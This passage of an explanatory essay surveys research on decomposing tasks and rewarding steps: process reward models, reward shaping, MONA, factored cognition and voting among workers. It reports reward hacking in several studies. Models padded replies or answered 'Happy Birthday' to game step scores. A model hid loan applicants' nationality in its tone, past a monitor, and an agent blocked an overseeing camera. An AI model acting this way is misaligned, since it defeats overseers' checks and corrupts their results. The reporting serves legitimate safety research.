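The wrong answers suggest why. Models often performed only one of the two operations, and the more examples they had seen of an operation alone, the more likely they were to perform only that one. They seemed to treat the atomic examples as competing examples of the whole task rather than of its steps. When Liu and colleagues changed the symbols in the composed task so that they no longer matched those in the atomic examples, adding more atomic examples made little difference, which suggests that the models had relied more on matching symbols than on their meanings.

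The effect resembles the negative transfer that Tulving found when people learned half of a word list before the full list. The causes may be quite different, but in both cases knowing a part interfered with the whole by encouraging the wrong approach to it.

Showing the intermediate result in each composed example helped some models but not others. Some models got the first step right but the second wrong. For example, a model might replace two words with their opposites, then take the opposites again while swapping the words, which undid the first step. Liu and colleagues then labelled every example with the steps it illustrated and put question marks where an atomic example had no information. The figures below are averages over all 12 models, with 30 examples of each atomic task and two of the composed task.

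| Examples in the instructions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 64% |
| Intermediate results in the composed examples | 67% |
| Intermediate results and labelled steps | 73% |

Eleven of the 12 models were more accurate with labelled steps than with questions and answers alone. Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why labels should help. The number of composed examples needed to guarantee accuracy grows in proportion to the number of steps if the learner does not use the task's division into steps, but only with the logarithm of that number if it is told which step each example belongs to.

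Stronger models may need this help less. One of the more capable models in the study, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, improved from 77% to 92% with intermediate results alone, and labels added nothing. Liu and colleagues did not test the most powerful models of the time, such as GPT-5.

### What larger models and more varied data can do

In some experiments, neural networks have learned very reliably to combine parts of a task. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained simple networks on artificial tasks that each combined several modules from a fixed set. Each module was a small piece of a mathematical function. Sixteen modules taken three at a time allow 560 selections, and the strength of each module could also vary. The researchers trained the networks on some combinations and tested them on others.

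Large enough networks trained on enough tasks did almost perfectly on new combinations. Their predictions accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs for each of the six ways Redhardt and colleagues described the tasks to them, including through examples. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible combinations. A network that memorised every combination would have to grow exponentially with the number of modules, but Redhardt and colleagues proved that one that captures how the modules combine need only grow in proportion to that number.

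These networks had to generalize from some combinations of modules to others, which is easier than generalizing from separate modules to combinations. Even then, they succeeded only if the training tasks covered the modules well enough. They failed when a module never appeared in training, and did noticeably worse when some modules appeared only rarely. They also failed when the modules fell into separate groups and no training task combined modules from different groups. Redhardt and colleagues proved that in that case, different rules for combining modules can fit the training data equally well.

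Training on atomic tasks alone seems to be the most extreme case of this problem, since each module appears only on its own. A larger network with more of the same data would still have no evidence about which rule is right. The Markov example posed the same difficulty when the coloured letters were practised with their colours hidden. A language model might still infer the right rule from its earlier training, which Redhardt and colleagues' networks could not do because they were trained from scratch.

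Variety also seems to matter more than quantity alone. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* reports that image-recognition models learned to handle new combinations of concepts when their training data was diverse, not merely plentiful. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found that a handful of composed examples could be enough for a language model if no shortcut gave the same results, while ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts had no effect. For instance, doing nothing gives the same result as a program that flips a picture twice, so a model could learn from that program without learning to combine steps. The finding held for models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, so within that range larger models still needed composed examples that allowed no shortcut.

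None of these experiments shows what would happen if a developer trained one of the strongest current models further on subtasks alone. Such a model would already have been trained on a great many complete programs, proofs and reports, and might already be able to combine the subtasks. Further training on subtasks could then improve individual steps of a task it can already do. The small language models had also been trained on plenty of complete work, but they had learned less from it.

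On the other hand, the tasks that are hard to oversee are much longer and less regular than thirty insertions and deletions. In the data-structure experiments, the researchers could list every operation and generate as many composed examples as they liked. Redhardt and colleagues point out that the process that generates real data is mostly unknown. A developer cannot calculate a coverage factor for writing a research paper, and might not realise that training left out an important kind of situation.

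### Competent engineering and rejected research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested strong models on realistic work. The study gave the central research questions of two unpublished machine learning papers to AI agents, which are models that can use a computer to pursue a goal over many steps. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

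The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, fixed faults on rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

One agent had to design a method for detecting when new data differs from the data a model was built for. It considered six approaches and discarded them all after small experiments within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent could design, run and honestly report experiments, but these experiments did not answer the question.

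The agents also had access to feedback on the whole paper. AI reviewers found many of the faults that human reviewers later found, and the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. But the reviews listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They revised the papers comment by comment, adding caveats and narrowing claims when they needed better data or a different approach, and the papers remained unconvincing.

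Kirgis and colleagues were not testing part-task training, though their result resembles a failure to get from subtasks to a whole task. They did not control what the models had practised, and they had no comparison model trained on complete research projects. The agents were also bad at some things that could count as subtasks, such as choosing suitable data and deciding when to abandon an approach, so better training on those might have helped. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the underlying problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to give up an early conclusion.

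The study covered only two research questions, and the reviewers had already answered both in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw many of the same faults, although this agent found a more realistic dataset. In earlier work, members of the team had used a similar set-up with an older model, and the agent built and released an iPhone app by itself, so agents like these can complete some long tasks with many dependent steps. While building an app, an agent can run it often to check whether the parts work together, but a research paper can compile without errors and still fail to answer its question.

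## What happens when each step is rewarded separately?

A developer can have a model attempt the whole task and reward each step of the attempt, instead of training it on subtasks alone. The model then practises each step in the situations that its own earlier steps create, which subtask training leaves out. But the developer has to combine many step judgements into one training signal, and the model may learn to score well on steps without solving the problem.

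### Teaching a model to mark each line

People cannot mark every step of every solution that a model writes during training, so developers collect a smaller set of marks and train a second model, called a process reward model, to predict them. It reads a problem and the solution so far, then scores the latest step, often by estimating the probability that it is correct. An outcome reward model, by contrast, learns only from whether final answers were right.

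In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer, using school mathematics problems. Annotators saw each problem with a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first major mistake in the model's solution. A step was a major mistake if it was false or had to be undone to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

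A developer can use the resulting reward model in two ways. The simpler is to have a language model write many solutions, 96 in this study, and use the reward model to help choose among them. The other is reinforcement learning. Uesato and colleagues had the language model propose 96 versions of the next step, kept the one with the highest score, and continued from there. They then trained the language model on the solutions built this way.

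Step labels are expensive, so many developers generate them automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual method, Monte Carlo estimation. A model starts from a given step and finishes the solution many times. If eight of ten attempts reach the right answer, the step scores 0.8. Fan, Cong and colleagues warn in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that these scores can fail to reflect whether the step itself is correct. For example, a step containing an error would score well if the model usually corrected it later.

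Fan and colleagues trained a small model to mark steps without step labels. The model checks each step, then predicts whether the final answer is right. It is rewarded only for that prediction, so careful checking should raise its reward whenever it helps predict the answer. Both methods are much cheaper than human marking, but they need problems whose final answers somebody can check.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

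Uesato and colleagues counted how often a model gave the wrong final answer, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a bad step. In one such solution, a model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and went on to the correct answer. These were the main results:

| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
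| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the last two rows, the same kind of reward model also guided the reinforcement learning. The figures for bad steps come from only 200 problems per model, and annotators often disagreed, so the small differences in the lower rows mean little. The first two rows are more informative. Rewarding only final answers produced about as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but considerably more bad reasoning behind those answers.

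The outcome reward model judged steps surprisingly well. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a correct step was easier to learn than working out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates users into saying they are satisfied.

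The case for process supervision became stronger in 2023, when Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released about 800,000 human step labels for a harder set of mathematics problems. They found that process supervision clearly outperformed outcome supervision, and their best system solved 78% of a representative sample of the test problems. The advantage may have been clearer than in the DeepMind study partly because the problems were harder and there were many more labels.

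Lightman and colleagues used the reward model to choose between finished solutions. Reinforcement learning tests a reward model more severely, because the language model learns to produce more of any kind of step that the reward model overrates. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want.

### Adding up the marks

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical formula that scores a whole solution by adding up its step scores, sometimes giving earlier ones less weight, so the total depends partly on the number of steps.

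Suppose a process reward model scores each step of three solutions to the same problem. The padded solution has twenty steps that restate the question and announce plans but never solve anything. None of these steps is false, so each scores 0.9. The correct solution has five steps, each scored 1.0. The flawed solution has nineteen good steps, each scored 1.0, and one fatal mistake scored 0.1.

| Way of combining the scores | Padded | Correct | Flawed |
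|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 18 | 5 | 19.1 |
| Average | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Product | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The sum ranks the only correct solution last. The average ranks it first but barely penalises the fatal mistake, because that mistake is averaged with nineteen good steps. The minimum also ranks the correct solution first, and it scores the flawed solution by its worst step, which is appropriate when one mistake ruins the answer.

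The product also works well here. It is equivalent to rewarding each step with the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct, a reward described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities. With this reward, an extra step can never raise the total. But that creates a reason to write as little as possible, because a solution with no steps has no doubtful steps to lower the total.

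In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared sums and minimums in practice. They trained a process reward model on the labels from Lightman and colleagues and used it to train three language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Under their minimum rule, every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst step's score, and later steps get no credit. This keeps each step's credit within the range of a single score, however long the solution is.

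With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Cheng and colleagues traced the collapse to the reward model's high scores for steps that contained only thinking about the problem. Summing widened the advantage of these steps over attempts to solve it, so the language model learned to produce thinking without a solution, much like the padded solution in the table.

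The minimum rule kept training stable for over 200 updates and brought the same model to 49.3%. Rewarding only correct final answers brought it to 48.3% but took about three times as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests. Combining the minimum rule with known answers for a tenth of the problems gave the best average, 53.3%.

Most of that last improvement came from one test, AMC23, on which the combined method scored 82.5% and the other two methods each scored 60%. Without AMC23, the averages are 46.0% for the combined method, 45.4% for step scores alone and 45.3% for final answers alone. The combined method also had the best average for the other two language models, by 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points, so the advantage may be real but is probably smaller than in the headline figures.

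The minimum rule delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. After about 270 updates with step scores alone, the scores rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had started to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step based on what comes before it, regardless of whether anything follows, so a polite opening can score well because it contains no mathematical error. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied only on step scores.

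Taking the minimum score stops good steps from offsetting a bad one, but a missing step has no score, so it can't lower the minimum. To notice that a solution is missing, the judge has to compare what the model wrote with what the whole problem required.

### Keeping the final answer in the reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1 and abandoned them. The report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the reasons, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises. Single steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned model of step quality also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it complicates the system. R1 was trained without a process reward model and reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1.

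This was one company's experience early in a project, and Cheng and colleagues later made step rewards work for longer than DeepSeek's account suggests. But two of the reasons apply more strongly outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) points out, for example, that when a model looks up documents as it reasons, a judge has to check each step against the retrieved passages as well as check its logic.

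Researchers in 2026 have mostly responded by tying step scores to signals that are harder to exploit. According to *VeriGate* (2026), language models trained directly on step scores can exploit systematic errors in the reward model without reasoning any better. Its method uses a verifier to control when step rewards apply. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that checks whether each step has the required form. Such a program is harder to exploit than a reward model, but a step can have the right form and still be a poor choice.

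*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with wrong solutions that score highly because each step reads fluently. It takes a group of wrong solutions and subtracts their average step score from each solution's score. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, for example, become +0.3, 0 and −0.3. The model can still learn which wrong attempt was most promising, but wrong attempts as a group earn no bonus for good-looking steps.

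A developer can also mix the two kinds of reward. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) uses the formula

R = λ × (share of correct steps) + (1 − λ) × (1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0)

and sets λ, the weight on the steps, to 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. Suppose one solution has 95% correct steps and a wrong answer, and another has 80% correct steps and a right answer. With λ at 0.9, the wrong answer wins by 0.855 to 0.82. With λ at 0.5, the right answer wins by 0.9 to 0.475.

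All of these methods except the program that checks the form of steps depend on knowing whether some final answers are right. They suit mathematics problems with recorded answers, where step feedback mainly speeds up learning. They are less useful to an overseer who supervises steps because nobody can judge the result, although Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that reliably judging a small share of whole solutions might help a lot.

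### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Researchers met the same difficulty before language models existed. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent rewarded only on arrival may ride at random for a very long time before it learns anything, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. In a version that rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it, the agent learned to ride in circles. Circling had become better than going to the goal, according to online notes on *reward shaping* (2021).

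Suppose the agent earns one point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight to a goal 100 metres away earns 100 points, plus the reward for arriving. Riding in a small circle that goes five metres closer and then five metres back earns five points a lap, and there is no limit on the number of laps.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can represent how promising the state looks. When the agent moves from s to s′, it earns the extra reward

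F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. With γ = 1, riding five metres closer earns five points and riding five metres back loses them, so a lap earns nothing.

The same cancellation happens on any route. If an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, its discounted extra rewards add up to

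[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the potential is zero wherever the task ends, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. From a given start, the extra reward shifts the total for every policy, or rule for choosing actions, by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form can make a worse policy come out best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

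A person's approval of individual steps generally lacks this form, because a reviewer may approve of a step forward without disapproving equally when a later step undoes it. Each new line of a written solution adds to the text, so a model cannot circle back to an earlier state, but it can pad the solution. To satisfy the theorem, the supervisor would have to take back all 18 points when the padded solution ended, leaving only the reward for the final answer.

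Some step scores are easy to put in the required form. If the score estimates the chance that the solution will end correctly, a developer can reward the change in that estimate instead of its level. Twenty steps of padding that leave the estimate at 0.9 then earn nothing. As long as the score is set to zero once the solution ends, even a very inaccurate estimate leaves the best policy unchanged, though it may slow learning.

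But the theorem shows only that potential-based rewards preserve the best policy for a reward the designer already has. A task that is hard to supervise may have no trustworthy reward for the whole, and the supervisor wants approval of steps to define the goal rather than to speed up progress towards it. Making that approval potential-based would stop it from affecting which policy is best, so the only available information about the goal would be lost.

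### Giving up some performance on purpose

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) accept that optimising step by step may produce worse results, but argue that the loss can be worth it. They worry about multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through several steps that each look acceptable. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans, because an early step gets credit for the later rewards it makes possible.

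MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) trains each step to raise only the reward for that step, so a step gets no credit for later rewards. The reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, so that the system still plans ahead. The system should therefore learn a long plan only if the overseer can see, at each step, why that step is a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested this in three small environments:

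| Task | What ordinary reinforcement learning taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests that were correct but trivially easy, and programs that passed them without solving the problem | More varied tests, and programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten version | Hiding the nationality in the tone of the rewritten version | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
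| Push one block into a hole, watched by a camera that ends the task | Blocking the camera with one block, then pushing both into the hole | Pushing one block into the hole |

The first two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, and the third used a simple grid. In the loan task, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time, so a model could earn much more reward by cheating and relying on nationality. The model trained the ordinary way described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and a monitor checking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged it. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's accuracy dropped sharply, while the MONA model's did not.

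In the two language-model tasks, both methods used the same rewards for each step, so rewarding the steps separately was not enough to prevent the hacking. The hacking depended on whether training let the first step earn credit from the second. The process supervision in Uesato and colleagues' study had already kept steps from earning credit from later ones by treating each step as a separate episode, and they had argued that this would remove the incentive to tamper with later feedback.

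The source of the approval also matters. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decision from each rewritten application and used the result as the approval for the rewriting. The rewriting model went back to hiding nationality in the tone. An overseer using MONA therefore has to avoid Monte Carlo step labels, which also come from outcomes, and instead judge in advance whether each step looks wise, which is slower and more expensive.

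MONA lowered the measured reward in both language-model tasks, but the developers lost little that they wanted. The programs were better by an independent standard, and the lost accuracy on loans had come from using forbidden information. The grid task gives a better idea of the real drawback. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the job less reliably. Agents needed to plan over more steps to do well, but planning further ahead sometimes brought back the camera trick.

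Rewarding each step on the overseer's judgment loses good plans that the overseer does not understand, along with bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which in 2016 played a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have marked it down. Go has a perfectly reliable final score, so giving up such moves would gain nothing. When the final score can be gamed, the overseer cannot tell whether a baffling step is a brilliant idea or the start of an exploit.

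For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct. MONA also does not prevent an exploit that fits within one step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

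Smaller steps are easier to check for tricks, but their value may depend more on what comes later. If a host had to approve each of a cook's actions, baking the tart three hours before dinner might look like a mistake. It is a good move only because the chicken will later need the oven at a different temperature. A host who did not foresee that would train the cook to stop baking the tart early.

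## Can workers who each see only one part complete a large task?

In most of the experiments so far, one learner or model eventually attempted the whole task. An overseer can also divide the work permanently, so that each worker does one part and never sees the rest. Nobody then has to learn the whole task, but each worker depends on what the others pass on, which was the difficulty for the four good cooks in separate kitchens.

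The non-profit Ought called this way of working factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a question about an unfamiliar field of physics, which is too little time to learn enough. But they can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. Each copy can call on 100 more copies, and so on. Ought wanted to know what such a tree of people could and could not do. Iterated amplification depends on the answer, because it trains a model to imitate what the tree would produce.

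*AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a course on AI safety, gives an analogy for each side. No individual could reach the Moon, but humanity did by dividing the work. But Garry Kasparov won a chess game in 1999 against a large team of amateurs coordinated by grandmasters. Neither case is very close to factored cognition. The Moon engineers knew what they were building and had years to learn their jobs, and every amateur could see the whole board. In Ought's version, a worker has minutes and may not know the larger question.

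### Ten minutes each

Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, describe an early experiment with people. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematics and code. One puzzle asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared notes document and code editor, and then someone who had seen none of the earlier work took over.

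The volunteers started 40 problems and solved only four, but that count understates how well they did. One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and the relay teams spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, or 48 hours in total. Fifteen of the chains had five players or fewer, so some probably stopped before a single person would have finished. Another chain gave an answer that was off by only 0.00000001.

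Still, the players lost a lot at each handover. One recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole ten minutes reading it. The longest chain had 41 players and ended with a bug in a single line of code, which nobody had found. Finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program, and players didn't have time to do that in ten minutes.

The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job. On one problem, for example, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which someone could do without understanding the rest of the problem. Players also began to label their notes and cross out dead ends, and some spent their turns tidying the document for the next player.

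Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay work by inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone. They had made no rigorous comparison, and players might have improved with practice. In the discussion below the article, Goldhaber added that the relay showed little about factored cognition in general, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each have caused the failures. The relay was also a loose test of factored cognition because players could read the whole problem if they had time, whereas in Ought's later software, Mosaic, each person saw only one subtask.

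### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) next divided a judgement into parts. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

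The judges had not read the review and saw one step of the argument at a time. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

At the best settings, which Ought chose after seeing the results, the judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, so 69% of their verdicts were right. Two other ways of combining the judges' estimates gave 59% and 55%, and rejecting every claim would have given 51%. People who saw a claim without any argument could only guess. Ought called the method brittle and could not tell whether dividing the argument into more steps had helped.

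The mistakes are more informative than the scores. Ought found nine false claims that had passed under one fixed rule for combining the estimates. In eight of them, the judges had missed that the evidence did not cover part of the claim. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which in the full review clearly meant immature adults. One was a college graduate. But the evidence that they were adults was scattered through the review, and the second expert could not find a short quotation that showed it.

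Some true claims failed for the same reason. A critic can spend two paragraphs showing that a film is good without writing any one sentence that says so. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases, and also proposed letting the second expert write explanations as well as choose quotations. It had not yet tested either change. In this experiment, the people who divided the argument had read the whole review. If the text were too long for anyone to read, someone would have to choose the relevant pieces without having read all of it.

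### Summarising a book from the bottom up

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, gave the divided work to a language model. They were at OpenAI, and used versions of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words. The procedure had three steps:

1. A program cut the book into short passages, and the model summarised each one.
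2. The program joined about a dozen consecutive summaries together, and the same model summarised the result.
3. The program and the model repeated this with the new summaries until one summary covered the whole book.

People trained the model by writing summaries for it to imitate and by choosing the better of two summaries. They worked on individual pieces of the tree, so they did not have to read the book. The same kind of feedback on whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

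Wu and colleagues trained the model first on passages from the beginnings of books, then added the first summary of summaries. By then it could already carry out the procedure for an entire book, although they went on to train it at every level. Most of the small language models trained on atomic tasks did much worse. One likely reason for the difference is that Wu's subtasks all involved shortening a text, so training on a few of them taught the model most of what the rest required.

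The finished summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. They included important events, but often left out important details or missed the broader context. One version of the model's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* mentioned a woman with breast cancer without explaining who she was or why she mattered. The best summary from a more thoroughly trained version read better, but began with the 2008 election and left out Obama's earlier life.

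*Task Decomposition*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, uses book summaries as an example of independent subtasks, because each summariser can work on a paragraph without understanding the whole book. But Wu and colleagues found that their model needed information about earlier events, so they also gave it as many summaries of earlier passages as would fit.

That solved only half of the problem, because the model still could not see what came later. In a detective novel, muddy shoes in chapter 2 may identify the murderer in chapter 30. The worker summarising chapter 2 has no reason to mention the shoes, and if they are left out, workers higher in the tree cannot restore them. Training did little to discourage such omissions, because each summary was rewarded separately, and a good summary of the whole book did not raise the rewards for the earlier summaries it relied on.

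Current models can read an entire novel at once, so few people would now summarise one this way. The same loss can occur in any task too large for one worker to take in, if an early worker has to decide what to leave out.

### A million moves without a mistake

Divided work has succeeded most impressively on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In 2025, leading language models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but almost always failed with many more.

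In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave every move to a separate worker, a fresh copy of the small model GPT-4.1-mini. Each worker received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It replied with one move and the new position, which went to the next worker.

If each worker is right 99% of the time, a chain of 1,048,575 workers will make about 10,000 mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues therefore had several workers attempt each move independently, and accepted an answer only when it led every other answer by k votes. With k = 3, the first three answers settle the move if they all match. If the second worker disagrees with the first, the lead returns to zero, and the move needs at least three more votes.

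To see how well this works, suppose workers give the right answer with probability p and otherwise all give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The first has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, and the second has k more wrong votes than right ones. The winning sequence is therefore more likely by a factor of (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵏ, so the chance of settling on the right move is

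pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p at 99%, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99 to 1 for a single vote, 99² to 1 with k = 2, and so on. Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer:

| Required lead, k | Chance of a wrong move | Expected wrong moves in the puzzle | Chance of finishing without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically zero |
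| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising k from 3 to 4 adds only about one vote per move. The lead needed for a given reliability grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task would need only slightly more voting at each step.

The subtasks have to be small for voting to work. A worker who made 1,000 moves in a row at 99% accuracy would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so there would hardly ever be a correct answer to vote for. The relay programmers had no voting to protect them from errors. Each built directly on one predecessor's code, so a single bad line could survive to the end of the chain.

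In the real experiment, the model's error rate was well below 1%, so Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

The calculation assumes that workers make mistakes independently, which was only roughly true. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain. On one move, some workers read the list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one, and the system needed 18 votes to settle on the right answer. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding any reply that was very long or in the wrong format, because confused workers tended to write such replies.

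Voting makes an error more likely when most workers share the same mistake. Suppose that on one particular move, 60% of workers give the same wrong answer and the rest give the right one. The right answer then wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and 16% with k = 4. One such move would probably ruin the whole solution, however reliable the workers were on the other million moves.

### What the puzzle supplied

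The Towers of Hanoi is unusually easy to divide, mainly because its decomposition is already known. Every worker received the same short strategy: move the smallest disk to the next peg if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves it alone. Following this rule solves the puzzle, so no worker had to plan, and nobody had to work out how to divide the task.

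The puzzle also has a compact state. A worker halfway through needed only twenty numbers in three lists and the last move, not a record of the half a million moves already made. But nobody reading a book knows in advance which details will matter, and a relay programmer might need to know why an earlier player had abandoned an idea.

Finally, a program could check the format of each reply, for example by confirming that all 20 disks appeared exactly once. It could also check whether two workers agreed by testing whether their answers matched exactly. Two good summaries of a chapter may share hardly any sentences, so counting votes for them would require judging whether they agree. Researchers already knew the right moves, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose k before starting.

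Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, finding a way to solve a problem, from execution, carrying it out. Their main experiment tested only execution. In a smaller experiment on long multiplication, models also proposed how to divide each problem and voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is a step towards finding decompositions automatically, although multiplication has well-known methods and exact answers. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no suitable decomposition, or none that anyone could find.

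They also suggest that narrow subtasks could make AI safer, because a worker who sees only one small step is easier to audit and has less opportunity to collude with others. But a worker who sees too little of a task to sabotage it may also be unable to notice that it has gone wrong.

### Why teams of agents fail

Developers usually give teams of AI agents messier work than this, such as writing software or researching companies. Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied records of such teams at work. Their collection contains 1,642 records from seven systems, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), and they sorted the failures into 14 kinds in three groups:

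- **System design:** an agent ignores its instructions, repeats steps it has already done, or loses track of the conversation.
- **Misalignment between agents:** an agent withholds information, ignores what another agent has told it, or guesses when it should ask.
- **Checking:** the team stops too early, does not check its result, or approves a wrong one.

The second group contains the expected failures of assembly, but the first and third include many mistakes that an agent could make alone. *The Ineliminable Anchor* connects the three groups to three places to check the work: the instructions each agent receives, the handovers between agents, and the finished result.

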